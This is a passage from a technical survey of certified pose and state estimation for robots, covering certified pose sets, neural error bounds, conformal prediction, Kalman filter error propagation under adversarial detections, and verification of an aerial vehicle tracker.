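| Runway stripes, simulated | 1,405 | 31 | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Road sign, raw camera images | 666 | 89 | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
| Road sign, denoised images | 666 | 49 | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

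Ladner and colleagues call these sets tight, but a set with a small volume in six dimensions can still be wide in each of them. If a set shrinks equally in every dimension, 1.17% of the volume leaves $0.0117^{1/6} \approx 48\%$ of each range. The road-sign region was 1 m wide in each direction, so such a set would span 48 cm, or 62 cm for the raw images. Real sets don't shrink equally, so the volume doesn't show their extent in each direction, which a planner needs.

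The method is also slow. Preparing the boxes for the simulated targets took between 10 minutes and almost two hours, which is acceptable because it happens only once. But the program takes more than 2 seconds to process each image, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels more than 2 m in that time. The tests ran in MATLAB on a laptop processor, and Ladner and colleagues expect a faster language and a graphics processor to help.

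Denoising made the real sets almost five times smaller, but the proof doesn't cover it because a filter that deletes isolated pixels may also delete part of the target's edge, which the method assumes never happens. Keeping the guarantee with the smaller sets requires a filter that provably preserves edges. The target must also be fully recognisable and the only object in the image, so fog or a tampered sign would invalidate the guarantee.

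### A perception network with an error bound

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) keeps a neural network in the estimator and uses the camera model to train and check it. The paper's geometric generative model (GGM) takes a pose and produces the image of a known flat target. It has the structure of a neural network, but its weights come from the camera's parameters and the target's dimensions, so it needs no training.

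To decide whether a pixel lies inside a convex polygon, the GGM computes one number $a_i$ per polygon edge, whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which is the case when

$$\sum_i |a_i| = \Big|\sum_i a_i\Big|$$

For a triangle with values −3, −5 and −2, both sides equal 10 and the pixel lights up. With −3, −5 and 2, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so it stays dark. ReLU units can compute the absolute values, since $|a| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. An ordinary graphics program would produce the same images, but writing the calculation as a network lets verification methods analyze it.

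The GGM, written $G$, generates images from random poses, and the perception network $N$ learns to recover the poses. The engineer then tests $N$ on a grid that has a point $\xi'$ within a distance $\eta$ of every pose $\xi$ in the region. If the largest error on the grid is $\varepsilon$, the error at any other pose satisfies

$$\|N(G(\xi)) - \xi\| \;\le\; \underbrace{L_G L_N\, \eta}_{\text{change in output}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{error at } \xi'} + \underbrace{\eta}_{\text{distance to } \xi'}$$

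The Lipschitz constant $L_G$ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and $L_N$ limits how fast the network's output changes with the image. The published bound replaces $\eta$ with $\eta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. Santa Cruz and colleagues found no identical images on their grids and set $\delta$ to 0. If up to $n$ pixels are wrong, the bound grows by $L_N\sqrt{n}$.

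The tests used a road sign and a scale model of runway markings measuring 30 by 10 cm. The grid spacing was 50 mm and 5°. The last row of the table is a simple reference calculated from the limits of each region. It gives the largest possible error of an estimator that ignores the image and always reports the middle of the region.

| | Road sign | Runway model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
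| Grid poses | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Median error on random test poses | 57 mm, 1.7° | 128 mm, 2.5° |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Always reporting the middle | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

For the runway model, the certified bound is worse than the bound obtained by ignoring the image. The network is usually far more accurate than that, but its worst-case error is large. A finer grid would hardly help, because $\varepsilon$ makes up most of the bound. Halving the spacing in all six dimensions would also multiply the number of poses by 64, and generating the existing runway grid already takes about two days at the reported speed.

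The bounds are also doubtful. Santa Cruz and colleagues use $L_G = 1$ without deriving it, and $L_N = 0.1651$ for the road sign. With these constants, moving the camera by 1,000 mm would change the estimate by at most 165 mm, so the estimate would be off by at least $(1000 - 165)/2 \approx 418$ mm at one end of the movement. The region is more than 1,000 mm deep, so it has room for such a movement, but the largest error on the grid was 375 mm. At least one constant must therefore be too small.

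The proof also has a gap because it needs a finite $L_G$, and none exists when the images contain only zeros and ones. Even an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a whole pixel. Replacing $L_G L_N \eta$ with $L_N\sqrt{m}$ could repair the proof, where $m$ is the largest number of pixels that can differ between the images at any pose and at its nearest grid point. Until someone calculates $m$ and uses it with a valid $L_N$, the figures of 434 and 2,033 mm are better read as test results with a margin than as proven limits.

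A comparison with classical methods shows why a reliable bound would be useful. On the road sign, a geometric solver combined with RANSAC, which fits poses to random subsets of points and keeps the best, had a median error of 3.7 mm, against 57 mm for the network. But it found a usable pose for only 84% of the images, and its largest rotation error was 66°, compared with 11.5° for the network. The sign is a triangle with cut-off corners, so it looks the same when turned 120°, and the solver sometimes chose the wrong orientation. The network avoided this because the pose region excluded the other orientations. If a robot could approach the sign at any angle, the ambiguity would affect both methods.

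### Other objects in the image

The GGM draws only the target, but a real image also contains other objects. Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the pose region into cells. For each cell, they define a mask containing every pixel that the target could light up from a pose in that cell, and they remove everything outside the mask from the image. The perception network then estimates a pose from each masked image, and a detector compares the masked image with GGM images from poses around the estimate. If one matches to within a threshold, the detector reports the target and its pose.

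If the masks remove all other objects, the method should return a single pose within the error bound. If some clutter remains but stays within the noise budget, it may return several poses, and the guarantee covers at least one of them. The robot can't directly check whether the clutter is within the budget, since it doesn't know which pixels belong to clutter. The threshold rules out false detections only if every image without the target differs enough from the generated ones. The proofs also use the Lipschitz constant of the GGM, so they have the same gap as the error bound.

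The experiment with a real event camera used the runway model, 27 cells and 1,320 frames recorded at 25 frames per second. Only two position coordinates and one angle varied, over ranges of 20 cm, 20 cm and 11°. The paper shows 12 frames with their errors but gives no error statistics for all 1,320, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not test the guarantee. The network took 4.2 ms to process the 27 masked images together, excluding the detector's comparison with generated images.

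### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but doesn't require a model of the network's errors. The engineer runs the network on labelled calibration images not used in training and gives each result a score, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions. With 199 calibration images and a target of 90% coverage, the threshold is the 180th smallest score. The prediction set for a new image contains every pose whose score would not exceed this threshold.

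The proof relies only on ranks. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It is therefore at or below the threshold with a probability of at least $180/200 = 90\%$. For $n$ calibration images and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) gives the general result:

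$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true answer in set}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit requires that no two scores are equal.

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, apply this to keypoints. For each keypoint, they multiply the distance between the true position and the heatmap's peak by the height of the peak. The largest product is the image's score, so a confident mistake gets a high score. With a threshold of 2, a keypoint gets a circle of radius 4 px if its peak is 0.5 and 20 px if its peak is 0.1. Because the score is the largest product, the 90% guarantee applies to all the keypoints at once.

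The pose set then contains every pose that projects the object's known 3D keypoints into their circles. If the circles contain the true keypoints, the set contains the true pose, so the set also has at least a 90% chance of containing the true pose. Yang and Pavone sample poses from the set, average them, and compute an upper bound on the distance from this average to any pose in the set. On photographs of partly hidden objects, the sets contained the true pose at the expected rate, but some bounds were very loose. When the circles were large, the rotation bound could reach 180°, which rules out no orientation.

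The 90% is an average over many calibration sets as well as many images. With one set of 199 images, the actual coverage typically lies between 86% and 94%. Coverage can also differ between groups of images. If easy and hard images are equally common, an estimator could average 90% by covering all the easy ones and only 80% of the hard ones. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a conditional coverage gap of about 30 percentage points for body-worn cameras, consistent across 12 participants.

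High confidence requires a lot of data. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that build a map while locating themselves in it. Its formula adds an infinite score to the calibration scores. With 99 calibration scores and a target of 99.9%, the threshold is the 100th smallest score, which is the infinite one, so the method gives no finite limit. That target requires at least 999 calibration scores.

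Exchangeability is the hardest condition for a robot to meet. Yang and Pavone note that it typically fails if the calibration images come from a single video, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. It also fails if the calibration images are simulated and the robot sees real ones, or if an attacker chooses the disturbance. A filter adds another difficulty because it uses many frames. Even with a 90% guarantee for each frame, at 30 frames per second the estimate can miss the true pose three times per second on average, and the misses may be consecutive.

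### Certificates of the best fit

Many pose estimators search for the pose that minimises the reprojection error, the total squared distance between the detected and projected keypoints. Fast methods such as RANSAC can miss the minimum without warning. An optimality certificate shows that a candidate pose reaches it. To check a candidate, a solver works on an easier version of the problem, called a convex relaxation, whose minimum can't be higher than the original problem's. If the candidate has an error of 4.0 and the relaxation's minimum is also 4.0, no pose has a lower error. If the relaxation's minimum is 3.1, the candidate may still be the best, but this method can't certify it.

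A pose certified as the best fit can still be wrong, because the certificate rules out a failure of the search but not an error in the keypoints. Suppose a flat sign faces the camera from 2 m away, the focal length is 500 px, and a network places every keypoint 25 px too far to the right. A pose 10 cm to the right of the true one then fits all the keypoints perfectly, and the program certifies it.

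*Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) estimates poses from point clouds and, according to Luo and Liu, also corrects the keypoints that the network detected. Its experiments measure the fraction of results that are certifiable as noise increases. This fraction matters as much as accuracy because the robot needs a fallback for results without a certificate.

### Choosing between them

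| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified pose set (Ladner and colleagues) | The set contains the true pose | Known, visible target; correct camera model; noise within budget; edges always lit | Up to 2 hours of preparation; 2 to 3 s per image |
| Network with error bound (Santa Cruz and colleagues) | The error stays below a fixed limit, once the proof is repaired | Known target and camera; valid Lipschitz constants; limited noise and clutter | Millions of generated images; a few milliseconds per image for the network |
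| Conformal pose set (Yang and Pavone) | The set contains the true pose with a stated probability | Exchangeable calibration and operating images; known 3D keypoints and camera | Labelled images; an optimisation per image to bound the error |
| Optimality certificate | No other pose fits the keypoints better | Accurate keypoints, if the pose is to be correct | A convex relaxation per image, which may give no certificate |

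For a slow robot near a standard marker, the certified pose set is the best supported option because its assumptions are explicit and the results of real-image tests are consistent with it. Conformal prediction is more practical for objects without a simple flat shape, if the system can tolerate the stated miss rate. An optimality certificate is a useful addition to either method but can't replace it.

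The first and third methods can also be combined. Ladner and colleagues chose their noise budget of 3,072 pixels, 1% of the image, from experience with their camera, and their proof doesn't cover noisier images. An engineer could instead count the wrong pixels in 138 calibration images and use the largest count as the budget. If the next image is exchangeable with these, it stays within the budget with probability at least $138/139 \approx 99.3\%$. The certified set then contains the true pose with at least that probability, as long as the other assumptions hold.

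## Following an error bound through the filter over time

The guarantees so far apply to a single frame. A Kalman filter carries part of each frame's error into later frames, so the engineer also has to calculate how large the error can grow. This calculation is short if the filter has a fixed gain, accepts every detection, and never switches to another object.

### How one wrong detection fades

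Let $e_k$ be the estimation error at step $k$ and $v_k$ the error in the observation. If the object moves exactly as the motion model predicts, the filter's prediction and correction combine into

$$e_k = (I - KH)F\,e_{k-1} + K v_k$$

$F$ carries the old error forward one step, $I - KH$ gives the part that remains after the correction, and $K v_k$ is the new error. If the object's motion departs from the model by $w_k$, the right-hand side gains the term $-(I-KH)w_k$.

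This extra term disappears if $e_k$ is the deviation of an attacked track from the original, because both tracks follow the same object. Then $v_k$ is the distance the disturbance moves the detection, which a network verifier can bound. Huang and colleagues consider only missed detections, not shifted ones.

Take a filter that estimates position and velocity along one image axis, with a time step of 1 and gains of 0.5 for position and 0.2 for velocity:

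$$F = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \quad H = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\end{bmatrix}, \quad K = \begin{bmatrix}0.5\\ 0.2\end{bmatrix}, \quad M = (I-KH)F = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ -0.2 & 0.8\end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose one observation is wrong by 10 px and all the others are correct. The first error in the state estimate is $10K$, and each later step multiplies the error by $M$.

| Frames since the wrong detection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
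|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error (px) | 5 | 3.5 | 2.05 | 0.92 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Velocity error (px per frame) | 2 | 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.59 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −0.39 |

The position error changes sign because the corrections overshoot in velocity. It then decays toward zero because the spectral radius of $M$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. The eigenvalues are $0.65 \pm 0.28i$, so the spectral radius is 0.71, and errors shrink about a hundredfold every 13 frames.

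This is the resilience property for a linear filter. If the spectral radius is below 1, the filter recovers from a deviation of any size once the detections are correct again, so only the recovery time remains to be determined. In the example, the position is within 1 px after three frames. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, which measures position and velocity together, the deviation is still 1.09 then and falls below 1 a frame later.

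### A disturbance in every frame

Robustness requires a bound on the deviation while the disturbance continues. The errors from all earlier frames add up:

$$e_k = \sum_{j \ge 0} M^j K\, v_{k-j}$$

Let $h_j$ be the position entry of $M^jK$, which is the table's first row divided by 10. If every $|v_k|$ is at most $b$, the position error is at most

$$b \sum_{j \ge 0} |h_j| = b\,(0.5 + 0.35 + 0.205 + 0.092 + 0.016 + 0.024 + \dots) \approx 1.35\,b$$

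A disturbance of up to 10 px per frame can therefore cause a position error of at most 13.5 px. An attacker can get close to this limit by shifting the detections by −10 px for eight frames and then by +10 px for five, which gives an error of 13.4 px. Testing only constant offsets would miss the worst case, because under a constant shift of 10 px the error peaks at about 11.6 px and then falls to 10 px as the estimate settles at the shifted position.

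The factor depends on the filter's settings. With the noise settings that Huang and colleagues suggest for the aerial tracker, and time measured in frames, the gains settle at about 0.67 and 0.35, and the factor is about 1.24. A single wrong detection moves this filter's estimate further at first, but the error fades faster.

Propagating intervals from frame to frame makes the bound too loose here, because it replaces the entries of $M$ with their absolute values, so errors that should cancel add up. With $b = 10$, the bound grows by about 2.9 px per frame without limit and reaches 60 px after 20 frames. A zonotope with a separate noise term for each $v_k$ preserves the cancellation and gives the correct bound of 13.5 px.

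Another approach bounds the error's energy, the sum of its squares over time. *Worst-case Prediction Performance Analysis of the Kalman Filter* (2016) compares its worst-case bound with a bound on the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy. In the example filter, the largest ratio is about 1.4 for position. Twenty-five frames with disturbances of 10 px have an energy of 2,500, so the energy bound alone would allow an error of 60 px in a single frame. The energy bound is therefore more useful for limiting the total error than for keeping a robot away from an obstacle.

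The same calculation can also turn a requirement into a limit on the detections. The earlier requirement for the aerial tracker, with up to three successive disturbed frames, limited the position error to 10 px throughout and to 3 px from the fourth frame after the disturbance. If the undisturbed estimate is always within 2 px of the true position, the disturbance may shift the estimate by up to 8 px, and by up to 1 px from the fourth frame after it. Three disturbed frames can cause a deviation of at most $(0.5 + 0.35 + 0.205)\,b = 1.055\,b$, and at most $0.11\,b$ from the fourth frame after them. Both limits hold for $b = 7.5$ px, so the network verifier would have to prove that bound.

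### What the gate changes

The linear calculation assumes that the filter accepts all these detections, which must be checked separately. Suppose the gate accepts innovations up to 14.14 px, as in the earlier scalar example. A disturbance moves the current detection, and earlier disturbances have already moved the prediction, so over three frames the innovation can change by up to $(1 + 0.7 + 0.41)\,b = 2.11\,b$. For $b = 7.5$ px that is 15.8 px, enough to make the filter reject a detection. If the undisturbed innovations are at most 4 px, acceptance is guaranteed only up to $b = 4.8$ px.

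When a detection is rejected or missed, the filter makes no correction and $M$ becomes $F$, whose spectral radius is 1. If three missed detections follow the 10 px error in the example, the velocity error stays at 2 px per frame, and the position error grows to 7, 9 and 11 px instead of shrinking to 3.5, 2.05 and 0.92 px.

Missed detections also widen the gate and raise the gain. In the earlier scalar example, each missed frame adds 25 to the predicted variance, so the largest jump that one false detection can cause grows as follows.

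| Missed frames before the false detection | Gate (px) | Gain | Largest jump (px) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 0.67 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 0.75 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 0.83 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 31.6 | 0.90 | 28.5 |

Huang and colleagues' tracker stops when the trace of the covariance (the sum of its diagonal entries) exceeds a preset value. This limits how far the gate can widen, but stopping loses the track.

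Even a gate that never widens doesn't limit the total error. Suppose the original track has innovations near zero, and an attacker who can place detections anywhere always puts them 14.14 px ahead of the prediction, at the edge of the gate, where the gate still accepts them. The deviation then follows $e_k = Fe_{k-1} + 14.14K$, and the position error over the first five frames is 7, 17, 30, 45 and 64 px.

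Control theorists study this problem as stealthy sensor attacks, in which the attacker keeps the innovations below an alarm threshold. In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the critical question is whether such an attacker can cause unbounded estimation error. According to *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023), bounded innovations keep the states within a bounded set if the system matrix is stable. The constant-velocity matrix $F$ is not stable, so this result does not apply to it. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) computes reachable errors only for noise within a region of chosen probability.

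Some filters shorten a large innovation instead of rejecting the detection. *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers* (2019) uses such a filter and derives conditions under which the filter's prediction error stays bounded for a linear system without process noise. If the example filter clipped innovations at 14.14 px, a false detection 1,000 px from the prediction would move the position estimate by 7.07 px. A gate would ignore that detection, but the clipping filter keeps using correct detections after its prediction has drifted far from them.

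### When the filter could switch objects

A bound on small errors does not cover a switch to another object. If the filter starts to follow a car 18 px away, the observation error jumps to 18 px and then changes with the distance between the two cars. It can grow without limit even though every detection is accurate for its own car.

The same linear calculation can sometimes rule out a switch. Suppose the network always detects the target, no disturbance moves any detection by more than 2 px, the undisturbed innovations are at most 4 px, and neighbouring cars are at least 20 px away along the axis. Past disturbances can move the prediction by at most $1.70 \times 2 = 3.4$ px. The target's detection is then at most $4 + 3.4 + 2 = 9.4$ px from the prediction, while a neighbour's is at least $20 - 4 - 3.4 - 2 = 10.6$ px away. The filter therefore accepts the correct detection in every frame,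 and the deviation stays below $1.35 \times 2 = 2.7$ px.

With disturbances of 3 px, the two distances become 12.1 and 7.9 px, so the filter might choose the neighbour. The engineer then has to examine each possible choice of detection separately.

### A certified bound for a neural observer

The recursion so far assumes a known matrix $M$. An estimator that uses neural networks to represent the state needs a different proof. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one. In control engineering, an "observer" is a state estimator, and KKL stands for Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger.

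A KKL observer handles a nonlinear system $\dot{x} = f(x)$ with measurement $y = h(x)$ by changing coordinates. A map $T$ turns the state into $z = T(x)$, chosen so that $z$ follows simple dynamics:

$$\dot{z} = Az + By$$

$A$ is stable, so an observer that runs this equation from any starting point converges to the correct $z$. A second map then converts $z$ back into a state estimate. Exact formulas for the two maps are usually hard to find, so Berin-Costain and colleagues train a neural network for each.

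The learned maps are only approximate, and three numbers describe how far off they can be:

- $\bar{R}$ is the largest amount by which the first network violates the equation that defines $T$.
- $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the second network, which limits how much it amplifies an error in $z$.
- $E$ is the largest error after a state passes through both networks.

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes upper bounds on all three over a chosen region of states. For a diagonal $A$ whose slowest component decays at rate $\lambda$, the estimation error eventually satisfies

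$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \frac{L\,\bar{R}}{\lambda} + E$$

The first term resembles the sum over past errors. The faster the observer forgets, the less a persistent violation can accumulate. Berin-Costain and colleagues tested the bound on two standard oscillators. Each has two state variables, and the observer measures one of them.

| | Reverse Duffing | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of the equation, $\bar{R}$ | 0.000513 | 0.0077 |
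| Lipschitz constant, $L$ | 235.7 | 23 |
| Slowest decay rate, $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 |
| Error through both networks, $E$ | 0.0598 | 0.023 |
| Certified error bound | 0.181 | 0.112 |

These bounds are for the case without measurement noise. With noise of up to 0.033, about 1% of the peak output, the Van der Pol bound rises sixfold to 0.685. This is large, since the first state variable only ranges from about −2 to 2. Part of the increase comes from the published formula. Adding up the worst effect of the noise on each component of $z$, as in the filter example, gives a bound of about 0.57 from the same certified numbers.

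The bound applies after the observer has converged, so a robot needs the separate transient bound from the proof during start-up. The proof also has a gap in its use of $L$. The paper defines $L$ on the set of points $T(x)$ produced by the first network, a two-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space, but the observer's $z$ normally lies slightly off that surface. The verifier should therefore certify $L$ on a region that includes these nearby points. The method is still the clearest example of a network verifier producing a numerical error bound for a learned estimator, although neither test involves a camera or a controlled robot.

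In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) certify stability instead. Their observer uses a network to correct its estimates of the state and of an unknown disturbance. To prove stability, they look for a Lyapunov function, a measure of error size that decreases over time, and express the condition as a matrix inequality on the network's weights. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, so solving the inequality for large networks takes a lot of computation. They therefore first train the network at sampled error values and enforce the full inequality only in a second stage.

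The analysis also assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. If the disturbance keeps changing, the required decrease can't hold arbitrarily close to zero error, because the disturbance term outweighs the others there. The certificate is therefore better understood as a guarantee that the error reaches a small neighbourhood of zero, not that it disappears.

### What learned Kalman filters guarantee

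Another group of methods keeps the Kalman filter and learns part of its update. Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, start from an extended Kalman filter, which replaces nonlinear models with linear approximations at each step. Their network corrects the predicted covariance $C$ between state and measurement and a factor $L$ of the measurement noise covariance. The filter then computes

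$$S = C^{T}\hat{P}^{-1}C + LL^{T}, \qquad K = CS^{-1}$$

With this construction, $\hat{P}$, $C$ and $S$ always form a valid joint covariance, whatever the network outputs. Kim and colleagues prove that a measurement never increases the filter's stated uncertainty, and that the update satisfies

$$\|\hat{P}^{-1/2}Ky\| \le \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\|L^{-1}y\|,\; \sqrt{y^{T}S^{-1}y}\right)$$

The left-hand side measures the update in standard deviations of the predicted state. In the scalar example, $\hat{P} = 25$, $L = 5$ and the innovation is 10 px, so the update is at most one standard deviation, or 5 px. The network can't exceed this limit by changing $C$, but it could double the limit by halving $L$. The second term inside the minimum is the Mahalanobis distance, so a gate of 2 limits any accepted update to two standard deviations, which is 10 px here.

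A network that outputs the gain directly has no such protection. If the predicted variance and the measurement variance are both 1, a gain $k$ gives an updated variance of $1 - 2k + 2k^2$. The best gain, 0.5, reduces the variance to 0.5, while a gain of 1.5 raises it to 2.5.

As with an ordinary Kalman filter, these results do not bound the estimation error, because bounded updates can still accumulate. Kim and colleagues prove separately that small corrections keep the filter close to the ordinary extended Kalman filter over a fixed number of steps, but the proof only shows that a suitable constant exists, and the extended filter may itself be wrong.

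Another experiment tested fault rejection on a simulated robot that measures its distance and bearing to three beacons. On about 10% of the steps, all three bearings had the same error of 15° to 19°. The filter rejected 93.7% of the faulty measurements, compared with 83.9% for a tuned extended Kalman filter, and its root-mean-square estimation error was about 6% lower. The other 6.3% of faults entered the estimate, and an attacker with knowledge of the gate would choose smaller errors to avoid rejection.

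Other learned filters have only statistical support. KalmanNet learns the gain and doesn't compute a covariance, as *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* explains, so a Mahalanobis gate would need one from elsewhere. *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network for the covariance. With two state variables, the squared error relative to that covariance should average 2. The measured average was between 1.9 and 2.2 across five noise levels, compared with 3.2 to 27 for an earlier learned filter.

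An average over 1,000 test series can hide a dangerous failure. If one series had an error of 14 standard deviations, its square, about 200, would raise the average by only 0.2. The average also depends on the training data. In a follow-up paper in French, Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025) trained two versions on series with constant noise and tested them on series where the noise suddenly increased fivefold. Five steps after the change, the averages were 3.3 and 2.8, so the filters were overconfident. At that step, the mean squared error was about 2.4 times that of a version trained on such jumps and slightly higher than that of an ordinary Kalman filter with a fixed noise setting, although Falcon and colleagues conclude that accuracy remains high.

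A worst-case bound for a learned gain would have to cover every gain the network can produce. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) makes this easier because it limits each entry of the learned correction to the gain. But checking the spectral radius of $M$ for each possible gain is not enough, because the gain can change at every step. Consider two stable matrices:

$$M_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

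Both matrices have a spectral radius of 0.5, but their product has one of about 4.5, so an error can more than quadruple every two steps if the system alternates between them. The engineer instead has to find a single measure of error size that shrinks under every possible gain, and then add up the disturbances' effects as before.

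## Checking a whole tracking system by enumerating attacked tracks

If a disturbance can make the filter switch to another object, the verifier has to follow every detection the filter might select. *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does this for the aerial vehicle tracker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues describe their work as the first study of how to verify a learning-enabled state estimator. That conference paper covers robustness, and the longer article by Huang and colleagues adds resilience. Sun and colleagues had already defined the tracker as reliable if no adversary can push a track more than a set distance from the original.

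### From video to detections

The video comes from the Wright-Patterson Air Force Base (WPAFB) 2009 dataset. Each frame measures 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and a new one arrives every 0.8 seconds. A car covers fewer than 100 of the frame's 120 million pixels, so the tracker narrows down the search before it uses a neural network:

1. It aligns earlier frames with the new one to cancel the aircraft's motion.
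2. It takes the median of these frames as the background. A moving car covers any given pixel in only a few frames, so it doesn't appear in the median.
3. It subtracts the background from the new frame. The remaining differences are candidate moving objects.
4. A convolutional network examines the image patch around each candidate and decides whether it shows a vehicle.
5. In complex cases, a second convolutional network predicts where the vehicles are.
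6. A Kalman filter, whose state contains position and velocity, uses the detection nearest to its prediction if one lies inside the gate.

The attacker changes the patch around a car until the network no longer detects a vehicle. The size of this change measures how hard the detection is to hide. The attacker also knows the filter's matrices, so it can work out which detection the filter will use next.

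### Turning detections into a tree

Huang and colleagues model the tracker as a transition system, a set of states and the possible steps between them. A state is a pair $(s_k, P_k)$, the filter's estimate and covariance at step $k$. Each detection near the prediction gives one transition, to the state that the Kalman update computes from that detection. If the attacker hides all the detections, the filter skips the correction, which gives one more transition.

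The model also contains a cost for each transition and an order among the transitions that leave a state. The cost $\pi$ is the cost of hiding the transition's own detection. The order follows the distance from the prediction, since the attacker has to hide every nearer detection first. The total cost of moving from state $q$ to state $q'$ is therefore

$$c(q \to q') = \sum_{(q \to q'')\, \prec\, (q \to q')} \pi(q \to q'')$$

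where $\prec$ means "uses a nearer detection than".

In the earlier scalar example, the filter predicts pixel 100, its gate accepts detections up to 14.14 pixels away, and the gain is 0.5. Suppose the detections are the target at 102 and two other cars at 108 and 113, and hiding them takes 3, 4 and 5 units of effort, respectively. The attacker then has four options.

| Detection used | Detections to hide | Cost | New estimate | New variance |
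|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (target) | None | 0 | 101 | 12.5 |
| 108 | 102 | 3 | 104 | 12.5 |
| 113 | 102 and 108 | 7 | 106.5 | 12.5 |
| None | All three | 12 | 100 | 25 |

Each new state leads to a different prediction and may have other cars within its gate, so the options branch again at the next step. Repeating this for every attacked step produces a tree, and each path from the root to a leaf is one attacked track.

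The number of options at each step is finite, however strong the attacker is. Huang and colleagues illustrate this by attacking steps 5 and 6 of one track. Hiding the three nearest detections required an attack of size 10.47, and hiding a fourth raised this to 20.58. The deviation grew only slightly, because both attacks left the filter with a detection inside its gate. The gate limits the deviation only within a single step, since it can move and widen between steps.

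### Searching the tree

The algorithm first runs the tracker without an attack to obtain the original track. It takes the state just before the attack as the root and builds the tree by breadth-first search, which completes all the states at one step before moving on to the next. For each state, it lists the nearby detections, runs the Kalman filter with each one and records the cost. After the last attacked step, it continues every track to the end of the recording with undisturbed detections, which is necessary to determine whether the track recovers.

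A second algorithm divides the tracks into those that exceed the tolerance and those that don't. Among those that exceed it, the algorithm finds the lowest attack cost (for robustness) or the smallest maximum deviation (for resilience). The engineer compares this optimal value with the required threshold.

The algorithm also returns a representative track. Among the acceptable tracks, meaning those within the tolerance, this is the one with the highest cost (or the largest maximum deviation, for resilience) below the optimal value. If the lowest-cost failure has a cost of 7 and the acceptable tracks have costs of 0, 3, 5 and 9, the representative track is the one with a cost of 5. This gives the engineer an example on each side of the boundary between success and failure.

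The preprint's pseudo-code needs two corrections. It adds tracks to the two groups with a set intersection instead of a union, so both groups stay empty. It also initializes the optimal value to 0 and leaves it there if no track fails, so a tracker that no attack can break would fail every threshold. The value should be infinite in that case.

### Why longer attacks are harder to check

Breadth-first search takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, which grows exponentially with the length of the attack because each attacked step multiplies the number of tracks. In the scene described below, three attacked steps produce 17 tracks, or about 2.6 options per step. At the same rate, 12 steps would produce $17^4 = 83{,}521$ tracks and 20 steps about 160 million. In heavier traffic with ten options per step, 12 steps would produce a trillion tracks.

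Huang and colleagues prove that the robustness problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose from items with different weights and values. Suppose an attacker decides at each of $n$ steps whether to hide the target. Hiding it at step $i$ costs $v_i$ and adds $g_i$ to the accumulated deviation. The cheapest attack that exceeds a tolerance $W$ is the solution of

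$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i x_i > W, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

This is the minimisation version of the knapsack problem. The preprint starts from the better-known version, which maximises the value of the packed items under a weight limit. Choosing which items to leave out, rather than which to pack, turns one version into the other.

Repeatedly choosing the step with the most deviation per unit of cost can miss the lowest-cost attack. Suppose the three steps have costs of 3, 4 and 5 and cause deviations of 5, 6 and 8 px, and the tolerance is 10 px. This rule selects the first step and then the third, for a total cost of 8, but the first two steps together cause 11 px of deviation at a cost of 7.

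An algorithm that solved the robustness problem quickly for every such transition system could also solve every knapsack problem quickly. The problem is in NP because a failing track's cost and deviation can be checked in linear time. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a failing track exists within a given budget.

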